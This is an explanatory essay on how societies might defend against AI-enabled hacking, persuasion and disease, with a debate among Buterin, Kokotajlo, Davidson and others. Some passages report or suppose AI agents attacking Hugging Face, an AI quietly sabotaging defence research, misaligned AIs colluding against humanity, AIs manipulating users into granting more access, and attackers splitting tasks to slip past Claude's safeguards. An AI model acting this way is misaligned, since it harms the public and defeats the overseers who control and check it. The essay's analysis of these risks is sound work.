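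Other defences, such as multi-factor authentication, don't depend on a particular patch. The hacked service at Change Healthcare lacked multi-factor authentication, which Microsoft researchers estimated in 2023 reduced the risk of an account takeover by about 99%. Their study wasn't a randomised trial, and an attacker can sometimes persuade an employee to approve the login. Still, it protects against stolen passwords, which many of the AI-assisted hackers relied on.

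### The outages of November 2026

Patching quickly has drawbacks too, and American officials suspected that it had caused a series of failures affecting the public in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services began to fail on November 12, and the trouble lasted nearly 24 hours. The next day a fault grounded flights across the United States, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, according to Protos' *LIVE* (2026). JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA also had failures over the next few days.

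The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026). A security executive said companies were installing emergency patches on their most important systems within hours, often without full testing.

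The evidence that patching caused these outages is thin. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that officials have publicly tied only the NSA's outage to patching a flaw found with AI. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and the aviation agency blamed a flood of data from two routers. The director of national intelligence told Congress there was no sign so far that the outages were related, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). A CISA official compared that week with the previous 52 and found outages were up only "a little bit" (MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026)).

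Rushed updates are dangerous, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. Defenders could reduce the danger by rushing fewer patches. Of roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. If defenders could predict which flaws attackers would exploit, they could fix those within hours and test the other patches properly. But attackers may have ignored many of the other flaws only because writing exploits took too long, and AI is making that faster.

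### Safeguards on the model

Developers can also try to make a model worse at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this reduced its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over it.

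This result is unsurprising because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. A model that can find out why a program crashes has learned much of what it needs to crash one on purpose. Moonshot would probably have had to make the model worse at programming to lower the score much further.

Filtering may work better for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from a small model's training data. The model still lacked the dangerous knowledge after they retrained it on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material, and filtering did not make it worse at unrelated tasks. But it could still use dangerous information included in a question, and a wealthy attacker could retrain it for longer.

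That is unusually good for an open-weight model. Most safeguards teach a model to refuse without removing what it knows, so retraining can easily undo them. The developer of a closed model can also change its filters the same day a new trick appears, whereas the safeguards on a downloaded model have to withstand every trick invented later.

Restricted release temporarily avoids this problem. Anthropic said on May 22 that it was withholding models like Mythos Preview because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. It released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards, on June 9, about nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Defenders had that time as a head start.

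Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, but by May 22 open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Nobody can know how many attacks Anthropic prevented by restricting the model, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if it had released the model in April.

### Warnings, labels and marks of origin

Psychologists have run randomised trials of several ways to protect people from deception, including warning them in advance, which is sometimes called prebunking. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed YouTube users short videos about common tricks, such as blaming a scapegoat. When tested within a day, people who had seen a video were about 5% better at recognising the trick. Each view cost about five cents, so a government could reach a whole country quite cheaply.

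But people who can recognise a trick in a quiz may still fall for it. In later trials, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the benefit of written or video warnings could last a month, that it faded mainly because people forgot the warnings, and that reminders helped. The warning that made people somewhat less open to political persuasion by AI was given just before the conversation, so it was still fresh in their minds.

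Training works poorly against fraudulent emails. In a study published in 2025, researchers sent ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7% less often than untrained ones. A hospital would be unwise to rely on every employee spotting a convincing fake, especially now that AI can write a different one for each employee.

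Labels that say a claim is false have larger effects. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with more than 14,000 Americans and found that fact-checkers' labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Labels worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers, though they reduced belief only about half as much. But somebody has to check each claim first, and an earlier study found that labelling some false headlines makes people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones. Nobody can label claims in a private chatbot conversation unless the company that runs the chatbot cooperates.

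Labelling text as AI-written seems to do much less. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, which moved their opinions by almost 10 points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the argument made no significant difference, although nearly all of them believed the label. To make an argument less persuasive, a label probably has to give people a reason to doubt the claim itself.

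Provenance marks record where a picture or video came from and any edits to it. In a 2023 experiment with 595 people in Britain and the United States, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues found that these records often made people trust deceptive images less, but incomplete or invalid records sometimes made them disbelieve honest ones. Marks also help only if viewers see them. In 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a marked AI video to eight social media platforms, and only one told users that it wasn't real, in a description they had to click to open. A forger can also use software that adds no mark.

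All these trials concern material that many people see, and there is much less evidence about how to protect a clerk who can move a company's money. Anthropic describes a bank where Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email and made fake phone calls. This is encouraging, but it is a single case reported by the company that sells the model. A simpler defence is to require the clerk to call the requester back on a known number before sending a large sum, which would work even if the imitation were perfect.

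### Backup equipment and doing without

Most of the evidence about physical backups comes from drills and real disasters, because researchers can't black out a city as an experiment. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, flooding in the basement of NYU Langone hospital disabled its backup power, and staff had to move about 300 patients elsewhere. When almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, hospitals kept running on generators, and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. Backup power evidently works unless whatever cuts off the main supply also disables the backup, and an intelligent attacker would try to disable both.

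Damaged equipment is a bigger problem than an interrupted supply. A utility that orders a large transformer may wait two years or more for it. In a 2012 drill, the American government and a Texas utility moved three specially designed spare transformers from St. Louis to Houston and had them running within a week. A stock of spares could shorten a long blackout, but the machines are expensive and may sit in a warehouse for decades.

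Manual operation is cheaper to keep available, as Ukraine's electricity companies found, and it has also worked in factories. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro kept many plants running by hand when ransomware hit it in 2019, though the attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars. Some retired employees came back to help because they remembered the old paper system, but in another ten years there may be no such employees to call.

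Households can prepare as well. In 2025 the European Commission encouraged people to keep enough supplies for 72 hours, but the nursing researcher Tara Heagele, who reviewed the research on emergency kits in 2016, found a lack of evidence that they work. Preparation can also introduce dangers. During the Spanish blackout, three members of one family died, apparently from the fumes of a home generator.

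### How the defences compare

| Defence | Best evidence | Time to deploy | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing software flaws | A contest and thousands of real fixes | Minutes to write some fixes, over a year to install others | Software makers, volunteers and owners |
| Filtering training data | Test scores and retraining experiments | Months, before release | AI developers |
| Restricted release | No comparison with open release | Immediate, but temporary | AI developers, through lost sales |
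| Warnings and false-claim labels | Randomised trials | Days, but somebody has to keep checking claims | Platforms, governments and charities |
| Provenance marks | Small experiments | Years, because many companies must cooperate | Camera makers, software makers and platforms |
| Spare equipment and manual operation | Drills and real disasters | Weeks for training, years for transformers | Utilities, hospitals and their customers |
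| Household supplies | Very little | Days | Households |

Defences against persuasion have been tested in the best trials, but the effects are modest and the trials mostly concern headlines and videos. Physical backups have the weakest experimental evidence, though some have worked in real emergencies. For hacking, researchers have counted flaws and fixes in detail, but hardly anyone has measured how many break-ins the fixes prevented.

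Defences are quickest when a few companies can apply them for everybody else. A browser maker can update millions of computers in days, and a few DNA suppliers could improve screening for all their customers. The slowest defences need action from thousands of owners, many of whom gain little from the work. A volunteer who fixes a widely used program protects banks that have never paid for it, and a utility that buys a spare transformer may never need it. Governments could pay for such work, but Mother Jones reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA's programmes and that the agency has lost more than 1,000 employees.

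ARPA-H could test whether faster patching protects hospitals by offering its tools to a random half of the hospitals that apply and to the rest a year later. Researchers could then compare how long known flaws went unpatched in the two groups, how often intruders got in, and how many hours of treatment each group lost to failed updates.

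## How the view of the threat decides which defences look best

A trial of faster patching in hospitals could measure how well it protects them, but not how much safer it makes everyone else, because attackers who can't get into a hospital may try something else. The value of a repair therefore depends on who is attacking and what other options they have.

### Three routes and three attackers

Suppose an attacker has time for one attempt at causing a catastrophe. Hacking has a 5% chance of success, persuasion 3% and disease 1% (these numbers are invented). Defenders can either halve the chance of success on one route or halve the chance of completing a step that all three share, such as getting hold of a capable AI.

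| What defenders halve | Risk if the attacker picks the best route | Risk if the attacker picks at random | Risk if the attacker only ever tries disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Hacking | 3% | 2.2% | 1% |
| Persuasion | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Disease | 5% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| The shared step | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

A clever attacker responds to better computer security by switching to persuasion, so halving the risk from hacking cuts the overall risk only to 3%. Work on persuasion or disease alone achieves nothing, because this attacker would still choose hacking. Against a careless attacker who picks a route at random, improving any of the defences helps. Some accidents are random in the same way, as when Claude reached the Philadelphia police site. A cult obsessed with germs would use only disease, so computer security would be useless against it.

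The shared step does well in every column, but only because the example assumes that halving it costs no more than halving anything else. Hardening also looks better if defenders can close the hacking and persuasion routes completely, because even the cleverest attacker would then have only a 1% chance of success.

Hardening usually works on one route at a time. Alignment, which means making an AI pursue the aims its makers intended, works on every route if the danger is the AI itself, because an AI that has no aim of causing a catastrophe won't look for a way to cause one. But alignment doesn't protect against a terrorist whom the AI faithfully obeys. Restricting access to AI also affects every route, as long as attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

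### Bostrom's case for watching everybody

Restriction fails if a destructive technology is so simple that anybody can use it. Bostrom worries about this danger in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white, for useful inventions, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

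Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban physics research, but somebody would rediscover the method, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass. In reality, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which he attributes to luck.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from preparing a terrible crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or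 a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% is about 1.2 billion people, more than 100 times Sotala's threshold for a global catastrophe.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause such destruction would help surprisingly little. Bostrom thinks it plausible that nobody could deter more than one person in a million, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose a weapon of this kind has appeared, and nobody knows how many of them would have to use it to devastate civilisation. The number could be anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that 8,000 are enough is then about 65%, and halving the group to 4,000 lowers it only to 60%. (In Righetti's model of lone biological attackers, halving their number would halve the expected deaths, because attacks there are rare and each one does its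 own damage.)

Bostrom concludes that a general defence would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a camera and microphone around the neck, AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene when somebody does something suspicious. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Every country would have to take part, since a single refuge might be enough for an attacker. He also argues that governments might have to build the system before they need it, because it would take years to set up and they might get only hours of warning.

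He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true or say whether such surveillance would be worth the risk of tyranny. He also supports milder measures, including background checks in some biological laboratories and better monitoring of disease outbreaks. The evidence so far suggests that AI hasn't produced a black ball. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' study failed at laboratory tasks even with AI, and the victims of the worst hacks mostly recovered their systems.

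Universal surveillance would be a particularly dangerous defence against an AI with aims of its own, because it would depend on AI to interpret what the cameras recorded. Whoever controlled that AI could watch everyone and decide whom the police arrested.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that whether a simple recipe for disaster exists depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it. If that's right, people may be able to make some of these recipes harmless by changing the world before anyone discovers them.

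### Adapting to AI that anyone can get

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this approach adaptation and define it as reducing the harm from AI without changing what AI systems can do or who has them. They compare it to climate adaptation, which receives about 27% of climate finance. Most of the rest goes to cutting emissions.

Their main reason is that AI keeps getting cheaper to build. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments can supervise a few large developers, but they would struggle to supervise thousands of small ones and probably shouldn't try.

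Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to employees of an arms manufacturer. The company could make its staff's names and addresses hard to find (avoidance). It could let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval (defence). It could leave false documents on its servers, so that anyone who bought the stolen files wouldn't know which to trust (remedy).

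Like the shared step in the example above, a remedy can help against more than one route of attack. A hospital with good backups can restore its records whether the intruder exploited a software flaw or tricked a nurse. Some countries have rerun elections, and a rerun could undo the result of a successful deception if investigators found it in time. Remedies can't bring back people who have died, so avoidance and defence matter more against disease.

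In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, because a request often doesn't show how the model's output will be used. A persuasive email might be for marketing or for fraud. Attackers can also divide a crime into innocent-looking tasks, as the Chinese espionage group did with Claude later that year. Email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for biological materials work regardless of which model an attacker uses, or whether they use one at all.

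Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes society fragile. If those companies' models leak, people who relied on the restriction have no other protection, and a flaw in one widely used model can affect every product built on it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that restricted access may help in the short run but says it gains a few months at most. To gain more time, governments would have to control open-weight models, license new releases, and tighten the rules as training became cheaper.

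Some of their optimism looks less justified after the events of 2026. They had argued that an AI that interpreted its instructions dangerously would fail in minor settings first, and that its makers would redesign it before giving it more power. But OpenAI failed to act on an early warning before its agents attacked Hugging Face. They also expected automated searches for software flaws to favour defenders, but that depends on how many of the fixes users install. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and they want governments to pay for better protection.

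Someone can reject the view that AI is normal technology and still favour hardening. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* calls that view deeply wrong but accepts that its proponents' policies may be right, because it is too risky for defenders to slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### Buterin's answer to a superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind AI that people can control. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) defends hardening in a much more difficult case, the superintelligence that kills everyone in the race ending of AI 2027. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though its scientists have cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

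His most detailed argument is about disease. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might reduce the spread of airborne infections fourfold. Devices that immediately alerted people to an infection might reduce it threefold if those people then stayed away from others, and strengthening the immune defences of the airways might reduce it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity, so this reduction would bring that number to one or fewer and outbreaks would die out.

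Buterin offers these figures only as rough illustrations, and each depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If clean air prevents three-quarters of infections, but only in half of the places where people catch the disease, it prevents 37.5% of all infections, a 1.6-fold reduction.

| Measure | Buterin's reduction | Reduction if it covers half of infections |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air | 4 | 1.6 |
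| Immediate warning and quarantine | 3 | 1.5 |
| Stronger immune defences | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| All three | 18 | 2.9 |

A 2.9-fold reduction wouldn't quite stop the original strain of COVID-19, assuming each case led to about three others. Measles would still spread quickly.

There are also specific reasons to doubt each figure. Office filters do little to prevent infection between two people talking face to face, or infection spread by touch. A warning helps only if the sensor detects a new disease and the person can afford to stay at home. The immune treatment would have to work against a pathogen nobody had seen before. Multiplying the three figures assumes the measures don't overlap, but somebody who stays at home after a warning gets no further benefit from the filters at work.

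Still, Buterin's argument doesn't depend on stopping every outbreak. He thinks regular genetic sequencing of samples from the environment would make it very hard for a pathogen to reach the whole world unnoticed. An AI that was already powerful might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. He concedes that these measures wouldn't stop tiny killer drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but thinks neither could produce such a sudden and complete victory.

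He believes defenders will beat hackers in the long run, because software makers with good enough AI could find every important flaw before release. He cites a falling trend in errors per thousand lines of code, but this evidence is weak because an AI tool compiled the figures. His better argument starts from the scenario's own assumption that a hundred million superintelligent copies work at thousands of times human speed. If they couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes. People would still have to survive until software is that secure, and many reported flaws remain unpatched.

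Against persuasion, Buterin wants people to have an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours. Equipping everybody would take a long time, but he thinks starting with politicians, officials and key employees might be enough.

These defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of those authorities. The AI must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and unable to control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

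### Who would build the defences

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks these preconditions would fail in his scenario, as he explains in his annotations to Buterin's essay (Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). In the scenario's race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so there would be no loyal AI to put on people's phones. The leading AIs would also do most of the research on defences, and could quietly neglect any that threatened their plans.

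Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, suggested that the company could check for sabotage by its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defences and asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could run many impressive defence projects and leave out only those that would work. Some employees might become suspicious, but they would struggle to persuade the others. This is plausible, since the committee in his story keeps using Agent-4 despite much stronger evidence.

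Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, objected in the same discussion that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any people can think of. Suppose the example at the start of this section had a fourth route that nobody has listed, with a 20% chance of success. Even if defenders closed the other three completely, a clever attacker would still have a 20% chance. Alignment would help, because it works even on routes nobody has thought of.

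Limiting what the AI can reach might also help. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend that organisations decide where to use an AI, which tools to give it and what it may do with them, and grant only what each task requires. They think this matters even if alignment succeeds, because an AI with enough access could do enormous damage through an ordinary malfunction. Such limits reduce exposure on many routes at once, but they work only while people enforce them, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate users into granting more access.

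Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research into AI risk, doubted that defences would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Costello and colleagues' chatbot could already weaken belief in conspiracy theories, but nobody has shown that it works for people with psychosis or made it reach them automatically. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's doubt, because a defence only helps once people use it. But defences aren't always late. The DNA companies updated their screening before any known attacker exploited redesigned proteins.

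### Four assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the argument is about how capable the AI is. Hardening works well against attackers who use familiar methods, such as the criminals of 2026, who exploit stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. It is unlikely to stop an AI that can invent a method nobody has considered, unless that method still depends on something people can guard, such as a laboratory.

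Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that defenders whose AI was six months behind would lose, and would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. Davidson thinks six months matters less, because building robots and factories takes years. Each could be right about a different domain. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of work at the old pace. That might be decisive in hacking, but six months would still be too short to finish a factory that takes two years to build. Defenders face the same delay, so an AI might be able to make a pathogen before they have installed the filters to stop it.

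A third assumption is that defenders have comparable AI they can trust. Today they often do. For example, Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack on it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the only other AI of similar ability has also turned against people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thinks that several such AIs would probably cooperate against humanity and share the gains. Davidson replied that people could offer one of them a reward for informing on the others, and that courts would make the promise more believable. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth. The hundreds of agents that cooperated against Hugging Face are only weak evidence for his view, because they all came from one company.

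Buterin and Kokotajlo do agree that defences have a better chance if superintelligence comes later. Slowing AI and hardening society therefore complement each other, although people often present them as alternatives. For example, if a transformer takes two years to arrive, a two-year delay in AI helps a utility much more than a two-month delay, but only if the utility orders the transformer.

For misuse by people over the next year or so, most of these assumptions favour hardening, because the methods are familiar and defenders can use models at least as good as the attackers'. The main difficulty is lack of time. The case for concentrating on alignment and restriction is much stronger if one company is about to build a system far more capable than its rivals'.

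### Open weights and a single project

Buterin argues that opposing open-weight models becomes riskier if defence is possible, because people are most helpless when one AI gets far ahead of the others. Kokotajlo agrees. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour open models if AI stays controllable, concede that such models could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

A government can set different rules for different AI abilities. Thousands of hospitals and volunteer programmers could use a good hacking model to find flaws in their own software. Far fewer people need detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens to protect themselves, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed that filtering training data can keep much of it out of a small model. A government could therefore reasonably allow open-weight models that can hack, after giving defenders a head start, while requiring developers to filter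 out dangerous biology. This compromise would fail if filtering didn't work on larger models, or if the head start was too short for hospitals to use.

Whether several AI projects are safer than one depends on whether a single aligned AI could protect everyone from misaligned ones. Suppose each project has a 30% chance of producing an aligned superintelligence, independently of the others. If one aligned AI is enough to protect everyone, running five projects instead of one raises the chance of a good outcome from 30% to 83%. If one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, all five projects must succeed, and the chance falls to 0.2%.

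Racing one another might make the projects careless. If that reduced each one's chance of success to 10%, the chance that at least one of the five would succeed would still be 41%. But Demski pointed out that companies train their AIs with similar methods and data. If all five succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be no higher than with a single project.

Davidson opposes merging the projects into one because he thinks rivals are valuable in case only one company solves alignment. Kokotajlo wants international coordination, but agrees with Buterin that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward. Buterin's argument also leaves out that a lead gives a company time to work on alignment. Kokotajlo expects alignment to delay a company by more than three months, and a company that is six months ahead can accept that delay more easily than one whose rival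 is three weeks behind.

Governments could also try to stop one another from gaining a decisive lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce controls on AI. The paper proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead. Threats of attack might prevent a monopoly, but RAND's exercises showed how hard it is to tell who is responsible for an AI attack, which makes a policy of retaliation dangerous.

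### What the American proposals would do

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some sceptical Republicans might help them regulate AI. Donald Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". In September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies mainly on measures such as safety audits.

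*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make developers of the most capable models publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent reviews. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Independent reviews and incident reports are useful on almost any view of the threat. The power to suspend development makes most sense if a few companies have the dangerous models and officials can recognise the danger in time.

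As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding certain requirements. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that protect people better. Her proposal fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for several regulators, since one state may notice a danger the federal government has missed.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would apply only to systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing would be reportable. The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it, the break-in at Hugging Face, because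 that began during a test and involved an unreleased model. A shutdown order also couldn't recall copies of an open-weight model from private computers.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban would be the natural policy for anyone who accepts Demski's objection and doubts that alignment will work. But it would need other countries to agree, which brings back Bostrom's problem of global governance. Congress is also considering tighter controls on AI chip exports, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The controls might preserve an American lead, which could give American companies time for safety work or, in Buterin's view, leave the world more dependent on whichever AI is ahead.

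Two measures come closer to hardening. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that an executive order Trump signed in June includes voluntary checks on advanced models and aims to protect critical infrastructure. But his administration has proposed cutting the budget of CISA, the agency that helps infrastructure companies defend their computers.

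Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments neglect hardening because a president can press a handful of AI companies fairly quickly, whereas protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities requires Congress to find money and many agencies to work together. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the harm their models do, including harm from open-weight models they release. A government could spend the revenue on replacing old hospital equipment and paying the volunteers who maintain widely used software. Setting the tax would be difficult because the harms that matter most may not have happened yet.
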